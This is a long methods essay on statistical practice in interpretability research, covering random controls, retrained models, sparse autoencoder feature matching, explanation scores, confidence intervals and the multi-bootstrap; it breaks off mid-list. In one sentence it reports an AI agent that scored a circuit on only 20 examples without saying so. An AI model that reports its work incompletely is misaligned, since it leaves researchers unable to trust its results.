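For OLMo, the original draw of random heads was typical. For Pythia, removing the originally drawn heads made the model nine times as accurate, while the eight new draws only doubled its accuracy on average. Another draw cut accuracy to 0.65%, most of the way to the 0% that Xu got by removing the induction heads. A researcher with only that draw might have concluded that the induction heads mattered little more than random ones.

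Xu considers one seed enough if the control has a small effect in one direction, but calls for at least five if the effect is large or counter-intuitive. This rule uses the first draw to decide whether more are needed, but one draw can't show how much the draws vary. On Pythia, a first draw near 4% would have seemed small enough to stop at, even though the draws ranged over almost 28 points. Xu's main comparison may have this problem, since it removes only three heads from Pythia and uses a single control, which scored 4.40%.

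The rule would also have required more seeds for OLMoE in that comparison. Removing the induction heads lowered its accuracy from 4.80% to zero, but removing random heads lowered it to 1.30%, a drop almost three quarters as large.

It is safer to compare the chosen heads with several random sets from the start, since each additional set requires only another evaluation and no training. If the chosen heads were no different from random ones, they would have the largest effect among k + 1 sets with probability 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of random sets. They would therefore beat a single random set half the time and beat all of eight random sets 11% of the time. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes 19 random sets.

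## Retraining the language model or the sparse autoencoder

Xu's random controls, like the other repetitions described so far, left the language model's weights unchanged. Retraining Pythia 1B from a new seed would produce different weights and perhaps induction heads in different places. Whether this matters depends on what a researcher claims.

### One checkpoint or a recipe

Suppose a paper reports that a certain attention head in Pythia-14M connects ambiguous nouns to the adjectives before them. This claim is about one released checkpoint, so anyone can download the weights and check it, and no retrained model could refute it. If the paper concludes that small transformers develop such a head in the same layer, the claim is about models trained with a particular architecture, training text, initialization method and loss. Testing it requires other models trained the same way.

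*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky et al., 2021) distinguishes in the same way between a model artifact and the procedure that created it. A claim about the artifact is often enough. For example, a probe that monitors a deployed model has to work only on that model.

Repeating a probe on one checkpoint cannot support a claim about the recipe. Suppose a score varies between models from the same recipe with a standard deviation of B, and between probe runs on the same model with a standard deviation of W. With m models and k probe runs on each, the standard error of the recipe's average is

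√( B²/m + W²/(mk) )

If the standard deviation between models (B) is 0.10 and the standard deviation between runs on one model (W) is 0.05, ten runs on one model give a standard error of 0.101, and a million runs would still leave it at 0.10. One run on each of ten models gives 0.035. A researcher with only one model would not notice the error from B, because B doesn't affect the spread of the ten runs. The usual calculation, 0.05/√10, would give a standard error of 0.016, about six times too small.

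Sellam and colleagues measured both kinds of variation in BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. They trained 25 versions from different seeds, then trained five small classifiers on top of each frozen model to decide whom a pronoun refers to. They measured gender bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a classifier's gender skew and US employment statistics.

The 25 models had similar accuracy (62.6%, with a spread of 1.2 points), but their bias correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. The average correlation over each model's five classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.11. Sellam and colleagues also averaged random groups of five scores, ignoring which model each score came from, and those averages had a standard deviation of only 0.05. If the classifiers' seeds had no effect, the standard deviation for the models would be √5 times the one for the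 random groups, or about 0.11, which matches the observed value. Nearly all the variation therefore seems to come from the language model, although the figures are rounded and the classifiers could contribute up to about a third of the variance.

They also trained 25 more classifiers on each of a few models. The classifiers averaged 0.37 on the first model and 0.57 on the second. Training more classifiers on the first model alone would not have revealed that the same training procedure can also produce a model like the second.

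### Two families of retrained models

Few researchers have the computing resources to train language models repeatedly. Each BERT run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Sellam and colleagues therefore released their models, and van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released models from repeated training runs of the five smallest Pythia sizes.

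| | MultiBERTs | PolyPythias |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | One, with 12 layers | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M |
| Runs per size | 25 | 10, including the original |
| Checkpoints | The final one, plus 28 earlier ones for five of the runs | 154 per run |
| What a new seed changes | Initial weights and order of the text | The same; at 160M, three extra runs change only the text order and three only the weights |

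In PolyPythias, the general course of training was very stable across seeds. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions began to rise at around step 1,000 for every model size and seed, and probes for seven linguistic properties followed similar curves in all the runs.

Individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

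MultiBERTs fine-tuned on the same task agree much more often, on over 90% of examples in most tasks. They agree less on unfamiliar data. On sentence pairs designed to make simple shortcuts fail, two models agreed 88% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 82% if they didn't. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 points between pretraining seeds.

Van der Wal and colleagues' probes show that each run encodes about the same amount of information at about the same time. This is a narrower result than their conclusion that the models' representations remain similar across seeds. They measured how the representations shift by comparing successive checkpoints, but did not test whether two seeds store a property along the same direction. Such a test would first need a map between the two models, because independently trained models have no common coordinates.

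Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, were outliers, with spikes in training loss and unusually low final accuracy. Statistics of their weights departed from the normal pattern long before accuracy fell, though predicting the final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Researchers who study the 410M model should decide whether to include these two runs before seeing how they affect the result, or report results with and without them.

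Neither family includes a model with more than 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama-2 models with seven billion parameters that another group trained from different seeds, but those checkpoints were not public.

### The same attention head in nine more models

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used PolyPythias to check a finding about attention heads. They studied how Pythia models separate the meanings of ambiguous nouns, as in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences, they computed the distance between the two activations at the noun. These distances predicted 15% of the variation in people's ratings of how related the two uses are for Pythia-14M, and 52% for Pythia-410M.

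In the original Pythia-14M, two of the four heads in layer 3 began attending to the adjective at about the time this score rose. At the end of training, one of them gave the adjective 76% of its attention on average. But when Rivière and Trott inserted words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", that head mostly attended to "of", so it may simply attend to the previous word. The other head still attended to the adjective. Disabling these two heads lowered the score more than disabling the other two.

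They repeated the first part of this analysis on the nine new seeds, using all 154 checkpoints of each:

| Finding in the original model | Result in the nine new seeds |
|---|---|
| The score jumps early in training | Recurred at similar checkpoints |
| Attention to the adjective rises early in training | Recurred, with the largest changes between steps 1,000 and 2,000 |
| The head that attends most to the adjective is in layer 3 | Layer 3 in about half of the seeds, layer 4 in the others |
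| One head still attends to the adjective after "sort of" | Not tested |
| Disabling the heads lowers the score | Not tested |

The timing therefore seems to depend on the training recipe, while the exact layer seems to vary between checkpoints. The causal result so far applies only to the original model. Nine seeds are also too few to rule out a third placement of the head. If one run in ten put the head in some other layer, there would be a 39% chance of not seeing it in nine runs.

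Each new seed in PolyPythias changed the initial weights, the order of the text and how it was packed into training sequences, although Rivière and Trott describe the models as trained on the same sequence of tokens from different initial weights. Either the initial weights or the arrangement of the text could therefore have determined the layer. Runs that change only one of the two could help to separate these explanations, but they exist only for the 160M model.

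This result also affects how to repeat an intervention on retrained models. An experiment that always intervenes on layer 3 would miss the most attentive head in about half of them. Researchers should instead fix the rule for finding the head, apply it to each model's development set, and intervene on the head it selects. The head's number within its layer can't be used to match heads across models, because reordering a layer's heads along with their weights doesn't change the network's output.

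### Matching the features of two SAEs

The features of an SAE have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs starts with matching the features of one to those of the other. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly an activation switches the feature on, and a decoder direction, which the feature then adds to the reconstruction.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match features in four steps:

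1. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one SAE and every decoder direction in the other.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, using a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm.
3. Do the same with the encoder directions.
4. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

The algorithm chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which may not pair every feature with its nearest neighbour. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has 0.85 to B1 and 0.3 to B2. Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.2. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65. In practice, Paulo and Belrose found that the algorithm paired most features with their nearest neighbour,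 and the share of matches hardly depended on the method.

"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 features each, trained on activations from the sixth feed-forward network of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same data in the same order, and only their initial weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

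Training seven more SAEs for Pythia showed that some features recur in nearly every run while others hardly ever do. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight others, but about 35% were. The most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine SAEs and the least active in only one, though there were many exceptions.

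### What raises or lowers the agreement

With everything else fixed, the shared fraction fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or let more features be active at once. It rose with longer training. In GPT-2, older SAEs with a penalty on the total activation agreed more between seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement in GPT-2, but with the older type and smaller dictionaries.

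High agreement is a poor goal by itself, since a researcher could raise agreement by making the dictionary too small to be useful. It makes more sense to compare agreement between SAEs that reconstruct the activations about equally well.

A shared seed can also inflate agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind researchers that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this result depended on the shared seed.

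More training data seems to help. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same matching method and threshold. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Training activations | TopK type, same partner in both pairings | TopK type, shared | Older type, same partner in both pairings | Older type, shared |
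|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

By 25 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference, so a good reconstruction does not imply that the features have settled.

This experiment varied the amount of data but probably not the seed. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both SAEs. With tens of thousands of features, this would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights. If so, the first and third columns of percentages partly reflect the shared starting weights, and SAEs with different seeds might agree less. The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Each activation was used only once, so with a fixed batch size,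 a smaller sample should also mean fewer training steps, but Ghosh and colleagues describe the number of steps as fixed.

Paulo and Belrose mention a more direct approach from 2024, which trains two SAEs together and pushes them to agree. This can improve the SAEs, but because they were trained to agree, their agreement is not evidence that a feature is real. Testing whether it is real would require a second pair trained from different seeds.

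### Whether different dictionaries are a problem

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing the activations, not a complete list of the features that a model uses. This is enough for some purposes. For example, a researcher who wants to detect legal citations only needs a feature that works on new text, whether or not another SAE contains it.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the disagreement. Suppose part of the activation varies only within a plane. One SAE might describe that plane with two perpendicular directions, and another with the same two directions rotated by 45 degrees. Both can reproduce every point in the plane, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 to a direction in the other. The two SAEs therefore have different features that span the same subspace. According to Ghosh and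 colleagues' summary of the work, the unstable features in real SAEs cluster in such reproducible subspaces and contribute little to reconstruction or prediction.

A test with artificial data shows how this can happen. The data came from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in many different directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

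The same test shows the limits of this defence. The 20 features in the plane were real, since the experimenters had put them there, but the SAEs mostly failed to identify them. Different dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the data equally well without matching the features that generated it. Grouping the examples in which exactly one unstable feature was active did recover some of the true directions.

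Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will approach the same features as one trained on all of it, but only under certain conditions. For example, the loss must have a single best set of features, apart from their order, and training must find it. If many sets are equally good, more data does not determine which one training finds.

What to report therefore depends on the claim. If a paper's conclusion rests on an individual feature, it is worth training a few more SAEs to check whether the feature recurs. If it does not, the researcher can check whether the new SAEs span its direction with several features.

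### Scores for feature explanations

Researchers often judge SAEs by automatic explanation scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where the feature is active. These scores can vary by chance with the SAE's seed, the choice of features, the examples and the models' responses.

Paulo and Belrose used such scores to test whether features found in only one SAE are meaningless. These features scored lower on average than shared features, but many scored well. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87, while its closest match in the other SAE scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for the contrast, so the gap is probably larger than usual.

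Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on random models scored about as well as SAEs on trained ones, and they repeated part of the comparison with five seeds on Pythia-70m. This is a useful check on the small model, but the gap between trained and random models was wider there than in larger models. The most surprising overlap was in Pythia-6.9b, where each curve is based on 100 sampled features per SAE. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages of 100 scores has a standard error of about 0.02, so the comparison could easily miss small differences between trained and random models.

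van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the scores depend on the evaluation procedure. They took about 250 features from SAEs on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and changed one step at a time. They tested four scores:

- Simulation asks a model to predict the feature's activation on every token.
- Detection asks which passages activate the feature.
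- Fuzzing asks whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it.
- Purity measures whether the strongest activations are limited to the concept described.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the variance between features divided by the sum of that variance and the variance within features. If the scores of different features vary with a variance of 0.01 and repeated scores of the same feature with a variance of 0.03, the correlation is 0.25. Values above 0.75 count as good. In each cell, Pythia comes first:

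| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

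Drawing new examples from the same corpus reordered the features almost completely. Under simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random selections would, or less. Low agreement between corpora is easier to explain when their content differs, since a feature for program code should behave differently on Wikipedia, but the scores also disagreed between two corpora of general web text.

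When only the wording changes, each feature keeps the same examples, so a lucky draw of examples raises its score under every wording. That luck is then counted as a stable difference between features, so the high values in the bottom row do not show that some features are reliably easier to explain than others.

Van der Ben and colleagues also find that the choice of corpus, examples, explaining model and wording together accounts for more of the variance than the type of SAE, and they warn that this may make comparisons between types unreliable. The warning applies most clearly to comparisons between papers, because a change of corpus can shift all the scores together. The mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four corpora.

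The problem is smaller within one study, because sampling noise affects each feature separately and mostly averages out over 250 features. The largest difference between two SAE types on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, on simulation. With 250 features of each type, the standard error would be about 0.09, so the difference is unlikely to be sampling noise. But the same two types were practically tied on fuzzing, so the result does not show that one is more interpretable in general.

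Averaging also helps with single features if the score contains some stable signal. If one draw has an intraclass correlation of r, the average of n draws has nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), the same formula as for steering vectors built from n pairs. Detection scores would need 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach a correlation of 0.75. For simulation and purity, the measured correlation is zero or below, so these results give no reason to expect a dependable ranking from any number of draws.

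## Reporting variation in a benchmark table

Even when researchers rerun every step of an experiment, a result such as "3.9 ± 0.2" is hard to interpret unless they also report how many runs there were, what changed between them and what the 0.2 measures. Many projects don't report a ± value at all. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reruns the code behind interpretability research and works through a checklist. Among 30 projects, 20 of them by AI agents, the most common consistency failure was missing statistical significance. The standard was strict, since the agent checked each project three times and a single failed check counted as a failure.

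### What to put in the table and caption

This table uses invented scores for two methods, which the worked comparison below explains:

| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation over seeds | Lead over B (95% interval) | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.90 | 0.16 | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.23) | 3 |
| B | 3.74 | 0.21 | – | 22 |

A suitable caption would be:

> The table reports log odds-ratios from five seeds per method. Each seed redraws the method's starting weights and the training sentences, which are the same for A and B. All runs use the same 2,900 test examples, so the interval covers only variation between seeds. Each method uses the setting with the highest mean development score over three seeds, chosen from 3 learning rates for A and 22 penalties for B.

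The caption has to give the number of test examples because readers will otherwise assume that the full test set was used. In one of the projects that Bai and colleagues checked, an AI agent had scored a circuit on only the first 20 examples without reporting that it had done so. The circuit's score was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 when the checking agent used the whole dataset.

Reporting the number of settings tried lets readers allow for selection bias. If the search was large, the curve of expected validation performance is also worth adding. If the researchers also selected the seed, as in the best-of-100 comparison of Gemini probes, the caption should give the number of seeds they chose from.

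Armstrong and colleagues set a good example. They list what each of their five seeds redraws, state that the evaluation prompts stay fixed, and mark the rows that come from a single seed. They also resample whole models to compute their intervals, because many of their 110 model pairs share a model. These intervals are two to three times wider than if they had treated the pairs as independent.

### Three numbers that can follow the ± sign

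The standard deviation describes the spread of single runs, and the standard error describes the precision of their mean. A 95% confidence interval is a range for the long-run mean, calculated from the standard error. For the five invented DAS scores from the beginning, with a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, that range is 2.55 to 3.05. If researchers repeated the study many times, 95% of such intervals would contain the long-run mean.

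For n runs with standard deviation s, the interval is

mean ± t × s/√n

With many runs t is 1.96, but it rises to 2.78 for five runs and 4.30 for three, because a few runs give a poor estimate of s. The mean plus or minus two standard errors contains the true mean only 82% of the time with three seeds and 88% with five.

Predicting what a second team will get from one new run requires a prediction interval, mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n), which is wider than the confidence interval. In the example, it runs from 2.2 to 3.4, so a new result of 2.4 would not contradict the original study even though it lies well outside the confidence interval.

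How a reader interprets an unlabelled ± can change the conclusion. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek with three seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They describe this variation as roughly twice the sampling error from their 1,000 test questions, which they give as "±3.4" points. The ratio is 2.5 if 3.4 is the half-width of a 95% interval, since the standard error is then about 1.7, but 1.3 if 3.4 is itself a standard error.

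### How many seeds

The table gives the half-width of the 95% interval as a multiple of the observed standard deviation. The last column gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation when the observed one is 1. Both intervals assume roughly normal scores.

| Seeds | Half-width of the interval for the mean | Range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.52 to 6.28 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
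| 10 | 0.72 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.76 to 1.46 |

Going from three seeds to five halves the confidence interval for the mean, which makes it the most worthwhile increase in the table. Three seeds can show that a result is unstable, but not that it is stable. For the Greek model, the results from three seeds are consistent with a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points and a mean between 63% and 85%.

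Comparing two methods takes more runs than describing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% level, each method needs about

n = 15.7 s²/d²

seeds, where s is the standard deviation of a single method's scores. A difference of one standard deviation takes 16 seeds per method, and half a standard deviation takes 63. The formula is slightly too optimistic when n is small. For a difference of two standard deviations it gives four seeds, while an exact calculation gives five or six.

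Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the same calculation with 90% power, which replaces 15.7 with 21. Their largest effect, 6.3 points, would need about 11 seeds for each version of the model, and an effect of 3.2 points would need about 40. They could not run enough seeds for either, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written.

Researchers should fix the number of seeds in advance. Adding seeds until a difference looks significant makes the usual confidence interval invalid, for the same reason that using a circuit's running score to decide when to stop an evaluation does.

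The assumption that scores are normally distributed can be badly wrong. Two of the Greek runs were almost identical and the third was nearly eight points lower, so most runs may score about the same while an occasional run fails. If one run in ten fails, five seeds will include no failure 59% of the time. Publishing the score of every run, at least in an appendix, lets readers see such a pattern and requires no extra runs.

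### A comparison with and without pairing

Here are the invented scores behind the table of methods A and B:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.90 | 0.158 |
| Method B | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.74 | 0.207 |
| A minus B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.055 |

If we ignore the seed numbers and treat the ten runs as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(0.158²/5 + 0.207²/5) = 0.117. With t = 2.31 for ten runs in two groups, the interval is 0.16 ± 0.27, or −0.11 to 0.43. It includes zero, so we could not conclude from these runs that A is better.

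The paired analysis uses only the bottom row. The standard error of the mean difference is 0.055/√5 = 0.0245, and with t = 2.78 the interval is 0.16 ± 0.07, or 0.09 to 0.23. A is clearly better here. This interval is narrower than the unpaired one because subtraction removes the variation that the two methods share across seeds, such as the higher scores for both on seed 2 and the lower scores for both on seed 3.

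Readers cannot see this result in a table that lists only means and standard deviations. The separate 95% intervals for A and B are 3.70 to 4.10 and 3.48 to 4.00, which overlap considerably. Readers cannot calculate the paired interval from them, so the authors have to compute it or publish the individual scores.

Pairing by seed makes sense when the seed gives both methods something in common that affects their scores, such as the same training sentences, test split or retrained language model. If seed 3 only sets the starting direction of DAS and the starting weights of a multi-layer probe, the two runs are unrelated. Pairing them does not make false positives more likely, but it widens the interval a little on average. Researchers have to decide whether to pair runs before they see the scores, because matching the runs by rank afterwards, best with best, would make almost any two lists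 of scores look closely related.

Two programs that start with the same seed can still split the data differently if one method draws a random number before the split and the other does not. A separate random number generator for the data avoids this. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) used separate seeds for the data splits, the order of examples and the random changes to training images.

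Repeated splits of one small dataset reuse the same examples, so their scores are not independent and the confidence interval is too narrow, whether or not the scores are paired. If a program generates the sentences from templates, generating new ones for each seed reduces the overlap.

### Seeds, test items and tasks

A benchmark score usually averages over seeds, test items and tasks, each of which adds uncertainty. Suppose a method's accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the choice of 100 test sentences adds a standard error of 4 points that every seed shares. With five seeds, the standard error of the average is √(2²/5 + 4²) = 4.1 points. Using fifty seeds would reduce it only to 4.0, while using 1,000 test sentences with the original five seeds would reduce it to about 1.5.

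*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes a similar division for tests of language models. Prediction noise is the variation in a model's answers to the same question, and data noise is the variation in its score across different sets of questions. Their variances add up to the total variance. Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of the data noise and, in some cases, lets researchers detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could.

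The spread across tasks is different from the spread across seeds. If method A scores 2.1, 4.1 and 6.1 on three tasks and method B scores 1.9, 3.9 and 5.9, the standard deviation across tasks is 2.0 for both because some tasks are harder than others, yet A leads by 0.2 on every task. Reporting A's score as "4.1 ± 2.0" would make this consistent lead look like noise. The benchmark score's variation across seeds can be measured by averaging over the tasks within each seed and taking the standard deviation of those averages.

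Spread across tasks does matter for a claim about tasks outside the benchmark, but the relevant spread is how much A's lead varies from task to task. In this example, the lead is the same on every task. That consistency supports a wider claim only if the benchmark's tasks are a reasonable sample of the tasks the claim covers.

Test items can also come in groups that tend to succeed or fail together. The swapped pairs in CausalGym are groups of two, but groups can be much larger. If each group has m items and any two items in a group have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). For 800 sentences in which each of 40 subject forms appears 20 times, with a correlation of 0.3 between sentences that share a form, the factor is 2.6. The standard error is then the same as for about 119 independent sentences.

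Clustered standard errors allow for this. They add up the deviations from the mean within each group before squaring them, so that errors in the same direction accumulate:

standard error = (1/N) √( Σ over groups (Σ within group (xᵢ − x̄))² )

where N is the number of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) did much to bring the clustering problem to the attention of people who evaluate language models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles it by resampling whole questions rather than their individual paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Correct ones would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

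### The multi-bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues developed the multi-bootstrap to combine the uncertainty from seeds and from test items in one interval. It needs the result of every seed on every item:

1. Arrange the results in a grid with one row per seed and one column per test item.
2. Draw as many rows as there are seeds, with replacement.
3. Draw as many columns as there are items, also with replacement, and use the same columns for every row.
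4. Average the cells in the drawn rows and columns.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

A paired comparison uses the same rows and columns for both methods and records the difference. If the two methods' seeds have nothing in common, the rows are drawn separately for each method, but the columns are still the same. If each language model has several probe runs, these are first averaged within each row.

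Resampling usually needs two changes for an interpretability benchmark. If items form groups, each column should be a whole group. If the benchmark has several tasks, items should be drawn from each task separately, so that every resample contains the same mix of tasks. Whether to redraw seeds separately for each task depends on what they control. DAS learns a new direction for every task, so its seeds can be redrawn separately for each one, but a seed for retraining the language model affects every task, so it should be redrawn once for all of them.

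Sellam and colleagues' study of gender bias shows what happens when researchers leave out one source. They tried to reduce the bias of their 25 BERT models by training them further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped at random. Each new model descends from an old one, so they used the paired version, and the bias correlation fell by 0.162 (p = 0.001). They then trained 25 new models on such text from the start and compared them with the further-trained ones, this time unpaired. The new models seemed less biased still:

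| What the bootstrap redraws | Average difference in bias | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |

Someone who resampled only the seeds would have reported strong evidence for training from the start. That evidence applies only to these 60 occupations, and the advantage could easily disappear with a different set of occupations.

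Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works for scores that are averages over items, provided there are many seeds and many items. They also expect it to work for measures such as AUC, but have not proved this. With three or five seeds, the bootstrap underestimates the variation between seeds, so the interval it gives is better read as a minimum width.

### Varying everything at once

Researchers have to vary each source of randomness separately to find out which matters most, but varying them all together gives a more accurate estimate of a method's average score. Bouthillier and colleagues showed this on five tasks, including image classification, two language tasks and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule.

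They first ran 200 seeds for each source of variation. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the examples or repeating the hyperparameter search. The usual practice of changing only the initial weights therefore leaves out most of the variation.

It also gives a less accurate average. Runs that share a data split share its luck, and averaging them does not remove it. If k runs have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

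k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent runs. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred runs are worth two. At 0.1, they are worth nine.

Bouthillier and colleagues measured this loss against a procedure that redraws everything and repeats the hyperparameter search for every run. When they tuned once and then varied only the initial weights, 100 runs were equivalent to at most two runs of the full procedure. When they varied only the data, 100 runs were equivalent to between two and ten, and when they varied everything except the tuning, to between two and 100, depending on the task. A set of 100 runs took 21 hours with a single search and 1,070 hours with a new search for each run.

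A study that varies fewer parts of the experiment across seeds will usually report a smaller number after the ± sign, although its average is less reliable. Readers cannot compare "± 0.1" in one table with "± 0.3" in another until they know what the seeds changed in each study.

For DAS or a multi-layer probe, it takes little extra effort to change the training sentences as well as the random initialization in each new run. Changing the test data is harder, since most benchmarks fix them. In that case the multi-bootstrap can serve as a substitute, because it at least estimates the uncertainty due to the choice of test items.

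Bouthillier and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding whether method A is better than method B, based on how often A beats B on the same split. The lower end of the 95% interval for this share must be above 50%, and the upper end above 75%. In simulations with 50 splits, the rule wrongly identified a method as better about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of the differences it should have found. When single runs were compared instead, these rates were about 10% and 75%.

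If scores are independent and normally distributed, a 75% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about one standard deviation. Detecting such a lead takes about 17 seeds per method, by the formula above. The rule fails with five seeds, as the invented comparison shows. A won all five times, so every bootstrap resample would give A a share of 100% and the interval would have no width. But if two methods were equally good, one of them would win all five comparisons one time in 16.

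### Intervals from few runs

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, has had this problem for longer, because its training runs take a lot of computation and their results vary widely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs, so the researchers drew small subsets of their own runs to see how much such results depend on luck.

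The median score over the games, which is the usual summary, needed 50 to 100 runs to be precise enough. Some published rankings were probably wrong. One algorithm appeared to lead because its score was the maximum of several evaluations instead of the score at the end of training. The older algorithm it had supposedly beaten scored far higher under the same rule.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals that resample the runs separately within each game. These had about the right coverage with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. Three runs are also too few for a single task. A resample of three runs consists entirely of the lowest score one time in 27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. It misses the true median whenever all three runs fall on the same side of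 it, which happens 25% of the time rather than the intended 5%.

Later work found that even ten runs can be too few. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computed several kinds of interval from ten runs of one algorithm on one task and compared them with the average over 250 runs. Four of the intervals were too optimistic and did not contain that average. In this example, bootstrap intervals became accurate at about 20 runs, and the estimated average at about 30.

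The two results are consistent because Agarwal and colleagues average over 26 games. Ten runs per game give 260 scores, and bad luck in one game tends to cancel good luck in another. CausalGym's average over 29 tasks would benefit in the same way if DAS's random variation is independent across tasks, but a claim about a single task would not.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarter of all scores and averages the rest. This gives narrower intervals, but I would be cautious about using it in interpretability. When tasks differ a lot in difficulty, the discarded scores come mostly from the easiest and hardest tasks, and readers may need to know about a method's failures on the hard ones.

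### Many tasks and many methods

CausalGym compares seven methods on 29 tasks. Testing all 21 pairs of methods on every task takes 609 tests per model. If all the methods were equally good, about 30 of these tests would be significant at the 5% level. Even a single pair of equally good methods has a 77% chance of a significant difference on at least one of 29 independent tasks.

Three standard corrections deal with this. Suppose five comparisons give invented p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.20:

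- Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests and accepts only p-values below 0.01, so one result survives.
- Holm compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Three results survive. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni.
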